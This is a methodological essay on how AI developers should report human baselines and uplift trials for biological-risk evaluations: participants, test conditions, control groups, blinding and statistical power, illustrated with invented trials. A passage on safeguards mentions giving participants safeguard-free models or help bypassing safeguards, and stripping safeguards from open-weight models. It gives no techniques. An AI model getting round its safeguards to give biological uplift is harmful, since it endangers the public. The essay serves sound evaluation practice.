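Detailed descriptions can reveal who took part, especially when a study uses a few specialists in a small field. STREAM lets reports omit information that would probably identify the people who grade a test. Criterion 5(i-a) has no such exception for the people who take it, although developers could still use attestation.

Developers should rarely need to withhold details of a baseline to protect participants' privacy, because the criterion requires only facts about the group. In the sample text about the 15 experts, the fictional developer counts each characteristic separately. A reader learns that two participants were virologists and that three had served on committees overseeing sensitive research, but not whether anyone belongs to both groups. A report can be similarly discreet about recruitment. For example, "All twelve work in one research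 group" discloses the bias without naming the group.

The conflict is sharper in uplift studies, where data on each individual are most useful. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends that researchers record as much as the rules for research on human subjects allow. A developer can keep these records private, run the important checks itself, and report the results. For example, a report can state that five of the six people who finished had worked in a laboratory before, which warns readers about the sample without identifying anyone.

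## What should a report say about the task and the test conditions?

STREAM's criterion 5(i-c) covers test conditions because they can affect scores. The virologists in the example passage would probably score higher with a day for the test than with an hour. To meet the minimum, a report must state how much time participants had and what resources they could use, such as the internet or biological design software, or state that they had none.

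For full credit, the report must also describe how the developer motivated participants to do well and how long participants actually spent on a typical question or the whole test. It must also mention any problems during the test, such as participants ignoring the instructions, and anything else about the setting that may have significantly affected the scores.

In the sample text by McCaslin and colleagues, the fictional developer gives its 15 experts eight hours, a limit it chose after a pilot with three others. The 15 experts may use the internet and some molecular modelling software, but no AI tools. They earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus of $50 for a score above 60%, $100 above 70% or $200 above 80%. They work remotely, take breaks when they like, and spend an average of 7.5 minutes on each question. Afterwards, 14 of the 15 rate their effort at 8 out of 10 or higher. One expert has technical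 trouble in the first hour and gets an extra hour.

The time people spent helps show whether the time limit held them back. Another of STREAM's sample texts describes a test with 48 questions. If these experts took that test, 7.5 minutes per question comes to six hours. A typical expert would then have had two hours to spare, so a longer limit would probably have made little difference. An average of nearly eight hours would have suggested that some of them ran out of time.

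Even this sample text leaves some doubts. An expert who works for eight hours earns $1,600 in base pay, so the top bonus adds only an eighth to that. The experts rated their own effort, and few people would admit to low effort to a company that had just paid them $1,600. The developer also doesn't explain how it enforced the ban on AI tools for experts working remotely.

### Weak effort on the human side

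Developers often work much harder to get good performance from the model than from the people. In STREAM's sample text on model elicitation, six full-time researchers spend eight weeks on elicitation, and the model answers each question five times so that the developer can keep the best answer. If that developer then emailed the test to twelve virologists and offered a small flat fee, it would be comparing the model at its best with people who were perhaps not trying hard. The human score would drop, which would increase the model's lead without any improvement in the model.

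A low baseline makes the model look better by comparison, which helps a developer that wants to advertise expert-level ability. In a safety assessment, it could lead the developer to add safeguards that the model doesn't need. Suppose the virologists in the example passage would have averaged 65% with more time and better pay. The model scored 60%, so a developer that treats the expert average as its threshold for concern would have wrongly placed the model above that threshold.

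A developer that wants to avoid extra safeguards has the opposite incentive. It could give the experts a week, a research library and large bonuses, which would raise the score the model has to beat. Readers need to know the test conditions to notice either kind of distortion.

STREAM draws much of its reasoning here from Wei and colleagues. It cites them on giving people enough time, suitable tools and well-designed incentives, and for the advice that the conditions should in many cases resemble those of the people who might misuse a model. However, STREAM grades only the description of the conditions, so under 5(i-c) a developer that gave its experts one hour and a flat fee can earn the same full point as one that gave them eight hours and bonuses.

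STREAM has no separate item on the instructions people received or whether they practised first. Both can affect a score. On a test without partial credit, an expert who doesn't know the scoring rule may leave out a statement they are only fairly sure about and get no credit for the question. A developer could report these details under the general requirement to mention anything that significantly affected performance, but a hurried one might not think of them. Including a sentence on instructions and practice in every report would be safer.

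### When people and the model take different tests

Criterion 5(i-b) mainly concerns the statistics of human performance, but for full credit a report must also disclose any important differences between the human test and the model's test. McCaslin and colleagues give two examples: the developer may have graded people only on questions that matched their expertise, or only on a random subset of the questions.

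Of these two shortcuts, using a random subset makes the human average less precise but doesn't bias it, while matching questions to each person's expertise will probably raise it. In either case, the developer can make the comparison much fairer with almost no extra work. If the virologists answered only 40 of 100 questions, the developer already has the model's answers to those 40 and can publish the model's score on them next to its score on the full test.

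The answer format can matter more than the number of questions. McCaslin and colleagues note that multiple-choice scores may correlate poorly with open-ended scores. Even two kinds of multiple-choice question can differ a lot in difficulty. For example, an expert score on the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses all-or-nothing grading, would not be comparable with a model's score on a version with one correct option per question.

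Differences in the interface are often harmless. In STREAM's sample text, the fictional developer puts the questions into an ordinary survey form with text boxes and discloses the change. The developer also states that all the experts took the full test. The criterion doesn't strictly require this statement, but it saves readers from guessing.

People who grade open-ended answers may be harsher or kinder when they know that a model wrote them. A separate criterion requires a report to state whether the graders knew. In its sample text, the graders don't know whether a person or the model wrote each answer, and they see the answers in random order.

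### Why identical conditions can be a mistake

Some test conditions can't be the same for people and the model. The fictional developer lets its model answer each question five times independently. A virologist can't do that, because they will remember the question and their first answer. People also get tired, and they need a page they can read and a way to type.

Other conditions should differ for the model and the experts, even though they could be matched. The fictional developer allows its model 120 seconds per answer, while the experts average 7.5 minutes. If it limited the experts to 120 seconds, it would mostly measure how fast they read. If it took away their internet access because the model had none, it would measure what they remember, although experts routinely look things up at work.

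The right conditions therefore depend on the claim. A developer that claims its model matches working experts should give the experts the time and tools they have at work. One that wants to compare the model's knowledge with the experts' could reasonably take the internet away from both. In either case, the model and the experts should get the same questions and be graded the same way, since otherwise their scores don't measure the same thing.

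This gives developers a lot of freedom, which they can abuse. Keeping the best of five answers from the model while giving experts one attempt may be sensible when looking for danger, but it is poor evidence that the model is better than experts. To address this, developers can also publish the model's average over single attempts.

### The example passage on test conditions

The example passage states that the virologists had "internet access", which covers resources, but it doesn't state how much time they had. The minimum for 5(i-c) includes both, so the passage earns 0 on this criterion.

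If the developer added "and four hours", the passage would earn half a point. It would still be unclear whether "internet access" included AI chatbots, and a strict grader might object to that. The following version would earn the full point:

> "Participants had four hours for the 50 questions and could use the internet but no AI tools. We paid $150 an hour, plus $100 for a score above 50%. They took three hours on average. Two ran out of time, and we marked their unanswered questions as wrong."

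The last sentence is the most informative because it lets a reader see that part of the gap between 41% and 60% may come from questions that two people never reached.

### Choosing a task for an uplift study

In STREAM's Appendix B, McCaslin and colleagues note that uplift studies usually can't test the real-world task, so researchers need a substitute that calls on the same abilities. Such a substitute is hard to design, and its quality is hard to judge. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose as much as they safely can, including how they chose and designed the task, why they measured the results as they did, and whether they consulted experts in the subject, but don't recommend any particular design.

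Four compromises come up repeatedly in the appendix, and each of them limits what a study can show.

- **Safety.** Participants may make something harmless that resembles the dangerous item, but the resemblance may be imperfect.
- **Duration.** AI may help people learn over months in ways that a study lasting a few days can't detect, and a developer may not have months before a release.
- **Scope.** Researchers can study one step closely or the whole pathway more loosely. If they hand participants a clear written protocol, they can see whether AI improves hands-on skill, but not whether it would have helped people find or write the protocol.
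- **Freedom of method.** There may be several ways to do a task, while the laboratory has equipment for only one. If the AI recommends another, participants can't follow its advice, and the study may understate its value.

Tasks done on paper or at a computer avoid many of the practical problems, because participants can choose any method without needing equipment. But many of the people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed were highly doubtful that such tasks can stand in for realistic threats. Reflection AI ran a trial of this kind for its Beam model. Twenty people without a scientific or technical education wrote plans with the help of either Beam or Kimi K3, a competing model, and a subject-matter expert graded the plans against a rubric. Reflection AI says that the trial was done outside a laboratory and that its laboratory trials, meant for more capable models, are at an early stage.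 It still concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift in biology. That conclusion is too broad because the trial tested only planning, and the sample was also small.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a paper on AI-related biological threats and their governance, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer tasks and laboratory work. It recommends measuring five things separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. Separate results would be more useful because a single figure for the whole task can't show where people got stuck, but they would require more measurements and probably more participants. A developer that can't measure all five separately can at least state which of them its task covered.

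The difficulty of the task matters as much as its realism. A study is unlikely to detect any help from AI if the task is so easy that people succeed without it, or so hard that almost everyone fails. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, volunteers without AI completed most of the protocol successfully, which left little room for improvement. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the tasks were considerably harder for novices than expert consultation and pilot tests had suggested, which may be why the trial had so little statistical power.

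Several people interviewed for Appendix B recommended pilot tests and expert advice to catch such problems early. Hong and colleagues' experience suggests these precautions help less than one might hope. Experts may find it hard to remember what a beginner finds difficult. A report should therefore give the pilot's results, including who took part and how many succeeded, rather than only mention that a pilot took place.

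The definition of success should also follow from the threat model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests that if the modeled threat is a lone, low-skilled person with few resources, researchers might test whether participants can finish the task with limited materials and no new equipment. If the same participants had a fully stocked laboratory, the results would be more relevant to a better-funded group.

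### The AI that participants actually used

In an uplift study, the treatment is a particular model with particular settings, used through a particular interface. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that reports often omit or barely describe these details and the prompts. It recommends "pinning" the model version, which means keeping the same one throughout the study. Otherwise, a participant who joins in the sixth week may get a better model than one who finished in the second, and the result will be an average over two treatments.

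Appendix B recommends that developers name the models that the treatment group could use, state whether the models' safeguards were on, and describe any extra tools. Some studies let participants use several models, which may improve their results because they can ask one model to check another's work. Zhang did this, so that study's more than fourfold gain in accuracy can't be credited to any one model. A developer deciding whether to release a single model would usually have to test that model alone.

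Safeguards can reduce uplift even when the model never openly refuses, because it may give harmless but useless answers instead. Whether to leave them on depends on the study's purpose. A trial with safeguards on estimates what an ordinary user would gain. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that participants may need access to a version without safeguards, or help bypassing them, if the trial is meant to show what a determined person might gain after getting past them. This second kind of trial matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can try to strip out its safeguards.

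A report should describe the interface participants used, because a clumsy one can make a capable model seem less capable. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, volunteers could communicate with the AI by video, voice and text, but the software was less polished than the public versions of leading models. The AI also invented details about the laboratory's equipment, which confused the volunteers considerably, and the interface made some of the problems worse. Without this description, a reader might have attributed any lack of uplift entirely to gaps in the model's knowledge of biology. Appendix B advises researchers to test a custom interface thoroughly before using it in a study.

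Nobody yet knows which of these conditions matter most. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which proposes a framework for measuring harmful uplift, lists features that might drive it: time pressure, access to tools, supporting software and the computing power a model uses while answering. The paper calls on researchers to develop theories that predict the effects of these features. Until such theories exist, readers can't reliably adjust a result from one set of conditions to another, so a report should describe even conditions that seem unimportant.

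### Training people to use AI

How much participants gain also depends on how well they use the AI. Some use it too little, while others rely on it too heavily and forget they can still search the internet. Most of the people interviewed for Appendix B thought researchers measuring the greatest possible uplift should train participants or recruit people who already know the tools. Training makes less sense if the developer wants to know what happens when an untrained person first uses a chatbot.

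If only the treatment group gets the training, any biology it teaches counts as an effect of AI. So does any confidence or commitment that people gain from the extra attention.

In the invented trial, six of 20 people finished with AI and four of 20 finished without it. Suppose only the treatment group took a course, and the biology it taught would have enabled one more person in the control group to finish. If both groups had taken the course, six people would have finished with AI and five without it, and the developer's uplift would have fallen from 1.5-fold to 1.2-fold.

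Training everyone mostly solves this problem but can create a smaller one, because people in the control group who have just learned how useful AI can be may be more tempted to use it at home. A developer that trains everyone therefore also needs to check what the control group used.

The developer of the invented trial could cover most of these points in a few sentences:

> "The treatment group used the release version of our model, unchanged throughout the trial, in our public chat interface with all safeguards on. The model refused at least one question from 14 of the 20 participants in this group. All 40 participants took the same two-hour course on AI tools before we assigned them to groups."

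A reader would learn from this that the course can't explain the difference between the groups, and that the 1.5-fold estimate is for people who stay within the safeguards.

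## What should a report say about the comparison group?

Uplift studies use a control group of similar people to estimate what the treatment group would have achieved without the AI model. Researchers can't observe this directly, because someone who has done the task with the model can't then do it for the first time without it. A report therefore has to show that the two groups differed only in their access to the model.

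One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that a control group always has some technology, so the result is always relative to that technology. Programmers, for example, had automatic code completion before they had AI assistants, so a study of the assistants measures what they add to it. Some uplift studies give the control group only basic internet search, while others provide human experts or other software. Unless a report lists the control group's tools, readers can't tell what the model was compared with.

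### One result against three control groups

Suppose a developer gives its new model to 100 novices and 45 of them finish a task. It also runs three control groups of 100 novices each. The numbers are invented, and the table ignores statistical uncertainty.

| Tools of the control group | Finished | Uplift from the new model | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet, no AI | 10 | 4.5-fold (35 points) | How much does the model help people who would otherwise have no AI? |
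| Internet and the developer's previous model | 30 | 1.5-fold (15 points) | How much more help does the new model give than the old one? |
| Internet and the best AI already available | 45 | None | What would this release add to the help people can already get? |

All three results are correct, and a developer could put any of them in its model report. The choice of control group can also determine whether a model crosses a danger threshold. One of STREAM's sample texts lists "Novice uplift effect of at least 30 percentage points" among the conditions for a higher risk level, but doesn't specify the control group. The new model meets that condition if the control group has no AI, but not with either of the other control groups.

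A developer that wants to know how capable novices have become should use a control group without AI. The previous model is a good comparison for checking whether last year's risk assessment still holds. Comparing with the best existing AI makes sense for a release decision, since a malicious person could use that AI instead. But if every developer relied on this comparison alone, each release might seem to add little risk, even though AI as a whole had raised the number of finishers from 10 to 45. The existing AI may also have safeguards that the new model lacks.

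Reflection AI's trial had no group without AI, so it can show whether Beam adds anything to Kimi K3, but not how much either adds to an internet search.

Zhang compared novices who had access to AI with both novices who had only the internet and experts. The fourfold gain over internet-only novices (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) measures the effect of access to AI. The comparison with experts shows whether AI brings novices up to a professional level.

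### What "internet only" means now

STREAM (McCaslin et al., Appendix B) notes that giving a control group the internet but no AI leaves much about the condition undefined. Search engines now include AI-written answers in their results, and people use AI to write web pages, so a participant who never opens a chatbot may still get help from AI. Anthropic has specified "2023 level online resources" for a control group, which sets a clear reference point. But parts of the internet had changed considerably by 2025, so researchers have to recreate the older version by blocking certain search engines or sites, or use another workaround.

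Hong and colleagues describe their control group in enough detail for a reader to judge how well the study kept it from using AI. Participants used laptops and smartphones supplied by the study, starting from a custom home page. Firewalls blocked AI sites and AI overviews in search results. Participants could use search engines, public databases, preprint servers, educational sites and online textbooks. The rules prohibited chatrooms, messaging apps, email and any other outside help.

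A control group behind a firewall that blocks chatbots may still read AI-written text on permitted websites. It is also less realistic than an unrestricted group, since most people can now see AI answers whenever they search. Researchers can sensibly block those answers if they want to measure what AI adds in total, but they should leave them on if they want to measure what one more model adds to the internet as it is. In both cases, the report needs to state what the control group saw.

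### The trial guidelines of May 2026

STREAM's appendix recommends reporting how researchers kept AI out of the control group, but not how they assigned people to groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers both. Christopher Kelly and seven co-authors wrote it through a mentoring programme for AI safety research, and none of them lists an AI developer as an employer.

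The guidelines are based on four kinds of validity from an established framework for judging experiments, the principle of transparency from the open-science movement, and trial practice in medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Each guideline includes practical steps, a rationale, the stage of research it applies to, and the kind of validity it protects. The paper discloses that the researchers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to suggest candidate principles and guidelines, which they then selected and revised. This is another reason to want the outside review and pilot testing that the paper calls for.

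The guidelines recommend that researchers explain why they chose the control, document how they assigned participants, state who knew which group people were in, and track what participants actually used. They don't assign points to these items, so nobody can yet score an uplift study the way STREAM scores a benchmark.

The guidelines and STREAM also treat secrecy differently. The guidelines describe four levels of openness: researchers disclose what they did, share their data and materials, have an independent party verify them, and have others repeat the analysis or the study. Under the guidelines, the strength of a causal claim should depend on which level the researchers have reached. A developer that can't share its materials would therefore have to make a weaker claim, whereas STREAM gives full credit for details covered by an attestation. STREAM's rule is easier for ChemBio developers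 to follow, but readers still can't check the attested details themselves.

### Why the guidelines avoid "uplift"

The paper prefers "AI evaluation RCT" (randomized controlled trial) to "human uplift study" as a main label, because the latter specifies neither the design nor the quantity that researchers are estimating. "Human uplift study" could also describe a study that tests the same people before and after they get AI, with no control group. The paper also argues that the word "uplift" presupposes improvement, which can bias how researchers design, analyse and report a study.

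Their alternative is to name the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison. The invented trial from the first section would be called "an RCT estimating the effect of our model on task completion for students compared with internet search". This wording is clumsy, but it would prevent much of the confusion in the table above.

Paskov and colleagues also call "uplift" a misnomer, but keep the term because it is already common in AI policy and evaluation. Developers will probably keep it too. They could get most of the benefit of the longer label by always stating the comparison with an uplift figure, as in "1.5-fold uplift over internet search without AI".

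"Baseline" is also ambiguous. Some trials use it to mean a measurement of participants before they start, and others use it to mean the control group. A test before the trial can't replace a control group, because people may improve through practice alone.

### Assignment and blinding

Random assignment prevents people from choosing the group that suits them, but it can still produce unequal groups by chance. Suppose eight of the 40 students in the invented trial are highly skilled with AI. If a computer draws 20 names at random for each group, there is nearly a one-in-four chance that at least six of the eight end up in the same group. If that is the treatment group, the trial may overstate how much AI helps ordinary students.

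*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends sorting people by AI skill and subject expertise, then randomising within each category. Four of the eight skilled students would then go to each group. The report should name the randomisation software, say who assigned people and when, and show how similar the groups were. It should also explain how the researchers kept upcoming assignments secret, because a recruiter who knows that the next place is in the treatment group might hold it for a promising volunteer.

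AI trials can seldom hide from participants which group they are in, as drug trials often do with a placebo, because people know whether they are talking to a chatbot. Control participants may get discouraged and try less, which exaggerates the effect of AI, or try harder to prove that they don't need it, which makes the effect look smaller. Researchers can make the groups' experiences more alike by giving the control group the same interface with the AI features switched off. When participants knew their group, a report should at least say so and describe any signs that this changed their effort.

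Researchers can still blind the people who judge the results. The guidelines recommend removing identifying details, shuffling the order of the work, and using graders who have no other role in the study. They also call for reports to state separately whether participants, study staff, graders and analysts were blinded, because "the study was blinded" could refer to any of them.

Expectations are harder to deal with. People who believe that AI will help may work with more confidence, and Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers have to decide whether to treat this as a distortion or as part of how people use AI. In a trial about misuse, there is a good case for treating it as part of use, since a malicious user would have the same expectations.

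### AI after hours

Restrictions on study laptops don't stop people from using a chatbot on another device. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants attended four-hour sessions five days a week, so anyone in the control group could have asked a chatbot at home in the evening. Longer trials are more realistic but give people more chances to do this. McCaslin and colleagues add that people may break the rules through carelessness or because nobody explained the rules clearly.

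They recommend monitoring participants, such as with software on study devices, and reporting what the researchers did to prevent violations. They also suggest describing notable violations and how these may have affected the results. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed an "amnesty" period after the study, when participants can admit to using AI without a penalty. Several preferred to design payments that give participants a reason to comply, rather than rely on catching violations.

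A report should also explain how the researchers handled data from participants who broke the rules. Suppose that, in the invented trial, two of the four control-group participants who finished had secretly used a chatbot. Excluding them leaves two finishers out of 18, compared with six out of 20 in the AI group, and raises the uplift from 1.5-fold to 2.7-fold. But those two may have been unusually determined people who would have finished anyway, in which case excluding them makes the control group look too weak.

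Some of the practitioners suggested removing people who break the rules. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead recommends keeping everyone in their assigned group for the main result, and adding a second estimate for people who followed their assignment. This is safer because removing people afterwards undoes part of the random assignment. The main result then measures the effect of offering people AI, even if some of them hardly use it. A safety team should check how many control participants also used AI before taking a small effect as reassurance.

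### Shared benches and changing models

People in the two groups can affect each other without breaking any rule. Appendix B gives the example of a participant who contaminates a shared laboratory hood (a ventilated cabinet for sensitive work) and spoils the samples of everyone who uses it afterwards. If both groups use the hood, the accident may cause failures in both and make a real difference between them harder to see. If each group has its own hood, all the failures occur in one group and could look like an effect of AI.

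Researchers can reduce the influence of one group on another by randomly assigning whole benches or teams instead of individuals, so that people who share equipment or talk to each other are in the same group. The trial then needs many benches or teams, because with only two, one careless person could decide the result. A report should state which equipment participants shared and how many people each accident affected.

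The AI available outside the trial can also change. Even if the treatment group stays on one version of the model, control participants may be tempted to use a popular new chatbot released during the trial. If the control group is meant to have the best existing AI, a new release can also mean that it no longer does by the end of the trial. Reports should therefore name the version used for comparison and give the dates of the trial.

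Outside researchers may not even know that a model has changed. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. The comparison between groups can still be valid if an update reaches all participants at once, but an update that reaches only some of them is more likely to undermine it. A developer that tests its own model controls the updates, so it has little excuse for allowing either kind during a study.

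The developer of the invented trial could describe its control group like this:

> "The control group could use the internet but no AI tools. We sorted the 40 students by AI skill and assigned them by computer, 20 to each group. The control group's laptops blocked known AI sites and AI answers in search results. In an amnesty survey, two of the 20 admitted using a chatbot at home, and both had finished the task. We kept them in the main result, where four of 20 finished. Without them, two of 18 finished. The graders did not know who had used AI."

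A reader can now see that the 1.5-fold figure depends heavily on two people, and calculate the alternative.

### Benchmarks without a human baseline

If a developer has no human score for a benchmark, STREAM asks it to explain why (criterion 5(ii-a)) and to give another way to interpret the model's score (criterion 5(ii-b)).

To meet the minimum for 5(ii-a), a developer must briefly explain why it has no human baseline. McCaslin and colleagues expect the reason will usually be that testing people was infeasible or uninformative. For full credit, the developer must support the reason with details, such as a rough cost or the sources it consulted. In one sample text, a fictional developer gives up on a baseline after consulting lawyers. Export controls would have limited it to participants who met a legal definition of "US persons" and required approvals that take six to twelve months.

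For 5(ii-b), a developer whose model is not at the frontier can meet the minimum by giving the result of a frontier model that scored higher. Any developer can instead ask experts which scores would be worrying, or use another credible process, if it describes the method. For full credit, the developer must also justify the comparison and describe its main uncertainties.

If the developer in the example passage had tested no virologists, it might have written one of these versions:

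| Text of the report | 5(ii-a) | 5(ii-b) |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model scored 60%." | 0 | 0 |
| "Our model scored 60%. Testing experts was too expensive." | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Our model scored 60%. Testing twelve experts for four hours would have cost $7,200, which we could not afford." | 1 | 0 |
| The same, plus "Ours is not a frontier model; the leading model scored 74%." | 1 | 0.5 |

The third version earns full credit for an excuse that few readers would accept from a company that can afford to train a large model, but readers can reject the excuse because the dollar figure is included.

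### Expert thresholds

In STREAM's sample text for 5(ii-b), a fictional developer asks eight biosecurity experts to set thresholds. They use a modified Delphi process, in which experts typically answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. After three rounds, they agree that a score of 45% to 65% is moderately concerning and anything higher is highly concerning.

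This ties the score directly to a level of risk, which a human baseline doesn't do. But the thresholds are still opinions about what a score means in practice, and experts can be wrong. Those who advised Hong and colleagues misjudged the difficulty of the laboratory tasks. The sample text doesn't mention any uncertainty about the thresholds, even though the criterion asks for it. A developer that copies this method should publish the range of the experts' answers as well as the consensus.

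### When human scores stop being informative

A human baseline is of little use if almost everyone gets full marks, and it becomes less useful once models are far ahead of experts. METR (2026) recalls that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. If a newer model also beats the experts on a test like that, the result doesn't help readers tell the two models apart. It was also unclear how much o3's result showed about whether a novice could do laboratory work with AI, which an uplift study can test better than more expert testing can.

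An old human score can still help readers judge how high a model's score is. McCaslin and colleagues value human performance partly because it is a steadier reference point than the best recent model. A developer that considers new expert testing pointless can report the earlier expert score, who the experts were, and whether they took the same version of the test as the model.

If developers compare each model only with other models, readers have no steady reference point and may miss a gradual rise to a worrying absolute level, because the comparison models are becoming more capable too. McCaslin and colleagues call this "ratcheting". Suppose five successive models score 38%, 43%, 48%, 54% and 60% on the test in the example passage. Developers could accurately describe each model as only slightly better than the last, since no increase is larger than six points. Yet the scores rise from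 three points below the virologists' 41% to 19 points above it.

In uplift studies, gradual changes in the reference point can also obscure a large change in capability, which a practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called a "boiling frog" problem. If the control group always has last year's AI, its performance improves every year along with the treatment group's, and the measured uplift may stay small indefinitely.

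Comparing a weaker model with a frontier model carries a related risk. A slightly lower score shows that the weaker model is not the most capable one available, but the weaker model may still be dangerous if the frontier model already is. To guard against ratcheting, a developer can publish one comparison with a recent model and another with a reference point that stays the same across reports, such as an expert score or a threshold it set in advance.

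## What statistics should a report give?

Human baselines and uplift figures are estimates from a limited number of people, and different people would have produced different numbers. A report should state how far off each estimate could be. It should also state which analyses the researchers planned before seeing the data, because anyone who tries enough analyses will eventually find a striking result by chance.

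### Scoring the human average

STREAM covers the statistics of a human baseline in criterion 5(i-b). To meet the minimum, a report must give a suitable summary of the human scores, usually the mean. For full credit, it must also give a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval with its confidence level, and disclose any important differences from the model's test. It must state the summary and the measure of uncertainty in the text, a table or a labelled graph. If the summary is neither a mean nor the same statistic used for the model, the report must justify the choice.

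McCaslin and colleagues make uncertainty part of the minimum for reporting the model's score, so a report that omits it earns nothing on that criterion. A report that omits it for the human score loses only half a point. The stricter rule would make more sense for the human score, which is often less precise because a developer can run a model ten times overnight but may struggle to recruit more virologists.

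The example passage gives a mean of 41% and no uncertainty, which earns half a point. It therefore gets one point out of three for its baseline:

| Criterion | What the passage gives | What it lacks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5(i-a), participants | Number, field and degree | Recruitment | 0.5 |
| 5(i-b), statistics | Mean score | Uncertainty | 0.5 |
| 5(i-c), conditions | Internet access | Time allowed, which is part of the minimum | 0 |

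### Twelve experts or four

This calculation assumes that the virologists' scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, meaning that a typical score was roughly 15 points from the average. Dividing 15 by the square root of 12 gives the standard error, 4.3 points, which measures how much the average would vary from one group of twelve to the next. A 95% confidence interval extends about 2.2 standard errors on each side of the average, so it runs from about 31% to 51%, well below the model's 60%.

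If the developer had tested only four virologists, with the same average and standard deviation, the standard error would be 7.5 points. The multiplier would also rise, from 2.2 to 3.2, because four scores give only a rough estimate of how much virologists vary. The interval would run from about 17% to 65%, which includes the model's 60%, so virologists in general might be as good as the model or better. A report that gave only the two averages would look the same in both cases.

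A report also needs to label its intervals. At 80% confidence, the interval for the twelve virologists is 35% to 47%, which looks more precise only because the developer has accepted a greater risk of missing the true average. Writing "41% ± 15" is worse, because the 15 could be any of three statistics. If it is the standard deviation, the 95% interval is 31% to 51%. If it is the margin of the 95% interval, that interval is 26% to 56%, and if it is the standard error, the interval is 8% to 74%.

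Even a well-labelled interval covers only the luck of the draw, not the bias from recruiting all twelve virologists in one research group.

The interval for the model's score has a similar limit. In STREAM's sample text, the fictional developer calculates it from ten runs of the full benchmark, so it shows how consistently the model answers those questions, but not how well it would do on others of the same kind. If we treat the questions on a 50-question test as a random sample of those the developer could have asked, a single score of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way.

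### The gap between the model and the experts

McCaslin and colleagues adopt Wei and colleagues' rule that a comparison needs comparable summary statistics and uncertainty measures for both sides. Without these, a reader can't tell whether an apparent lead or tie is due to chance.

The clearest way to report the comparison is to give an interval for the gap itself. If we treat the model's 60% as exact, its lead over the twelve virologists is 19 points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 29. With four virologists, the interval runs from −5 to +43. STREAM doesn't require this interval, and readers who instead check whether the two scores' intervals overlap, as many would, can miss a real difference. In STREAM's sample texts, a fictional model scores 47.3% (42.1% to 52.5%) and fictional experts score 62% (51.7% to 72.3%). These intervals overlap slightly, but if both texts describe the same test,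 the experts' lead is 14.7 points, with an interval of roughly 3 to 26, so it is probably real.

Wei and colleagues recommend power calculations, which developers can use to work out in advance how many experts they need. If the model's true lead were 10 points and the standard deviation of the experts' scores were 15, a test with four experts would detect the lead about one time in six at the customary 0.05 significance level. Twelve experts would detect it a little more than half the time, and about 20 would be needed to detect it 80% of the time.

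*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a paper on experiments in language processing, recommended power analyses before any comparison with a baseline and before collecting human evaluations. It also warned that human evaluations would probably need more people and more questions than was typical in the field. *Evaluation Cards* extends the recommendation to the number of model runs and calls for reports to state the smallest effect that a test could have detected. That number would be especially useful in a safety report, because a finding of no difference means little if the test could only have detected a very large one.

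### The interval around 1.5-fold uplift

In the invented trial, six of 20 people finish with AI and four of 20 finish without it, so the completion rates are 30% and 20%, a difference of 10 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.3 × 0.7 / 20) + (0.2 × 0.8 / 20), or 13.6 points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives an approximate 95% interval of −17 to +37 points. The developer's ratio of 1.5 has an interval of about 0.5 to 4.5, so AI might have halved the completion rate or more than quadrupled it.

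A significance test leads to the same conclusion. If AI made no difference, a gap of at least two finishers in either direction would still occur about 72% of the time.

The result isn't reassuring either. The invented trial's estimate is far below the 30-point threshold in STREAM's sample text, but its interval includes 30, so the developer can't rule out that its model reaches the threshold. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that reports on uplift studies state what the study did and did not have enough power to show. Here, the report would state that a trial of this size would detect a true rise from 20% to 30% only about one time in nine.

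Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. If four people in the invented trial's control group finish, eleven in the treatment group would have to finish for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level, which is a 2.75-fold uplift. If the true uplift is 1.5-fold, a developer that publishes only significant results will therefore overstate it.

Detecting that rise from 20% to 30% with 80% power would take about 290 people per group. Two recent proposals set stricter standards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses its 0.005 significance level because a false positive in a young field can set a bad precedent. At that level, the same study would need about 500 people per group for 80% power. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* considers a false positive less serious than missing a model that pushes a malicious user past a catastrophic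 threshold, so it keeps the 0.05 level but asks for at least 95% power. That would take about 480 people per group.

For a decision about releasing a dangerous model, the second view of the errors is more convincing. But the paper's example of the smallest effect worth detecting is fivefold uplift, which seems too high. A trial with only about 80 people per group could detect a rise from 5% to 25% with 95% power, but it would miss a doubling from 5% to 10% roughly three times in four. The smallest effect considered worth detecting can change the required size of a trial far more than the significance level does, so a report should explain why that effect was chosen.

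### What clinical trial standards require

SPIRIT 2025 is the medical standard for trial plans (protocols), and CONSORT 2025 is its counterpart for trial reports. Together they let a reader compare what the researchers planned with what they did.

**Preregistration.** Both standards require researchers to give the trial's registry, registration number and registration date, and to say where readers can find the protocol and statistical analysis plan. CONSORT also requires them to describe and explain important changes made after the trial began, including any outcomes or analyses they had not planned.

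**Primary outcomes.** The primary outcome is the result that the trial's conclusions mainly depend on. Under both standards, researchers must specify what they measure, how they turn it into a number for each group, and when they measure it. For the invented trial, "the proportion of participants whose product passes an independent check by day 14" would meet this requirement, unlike "success with the task".

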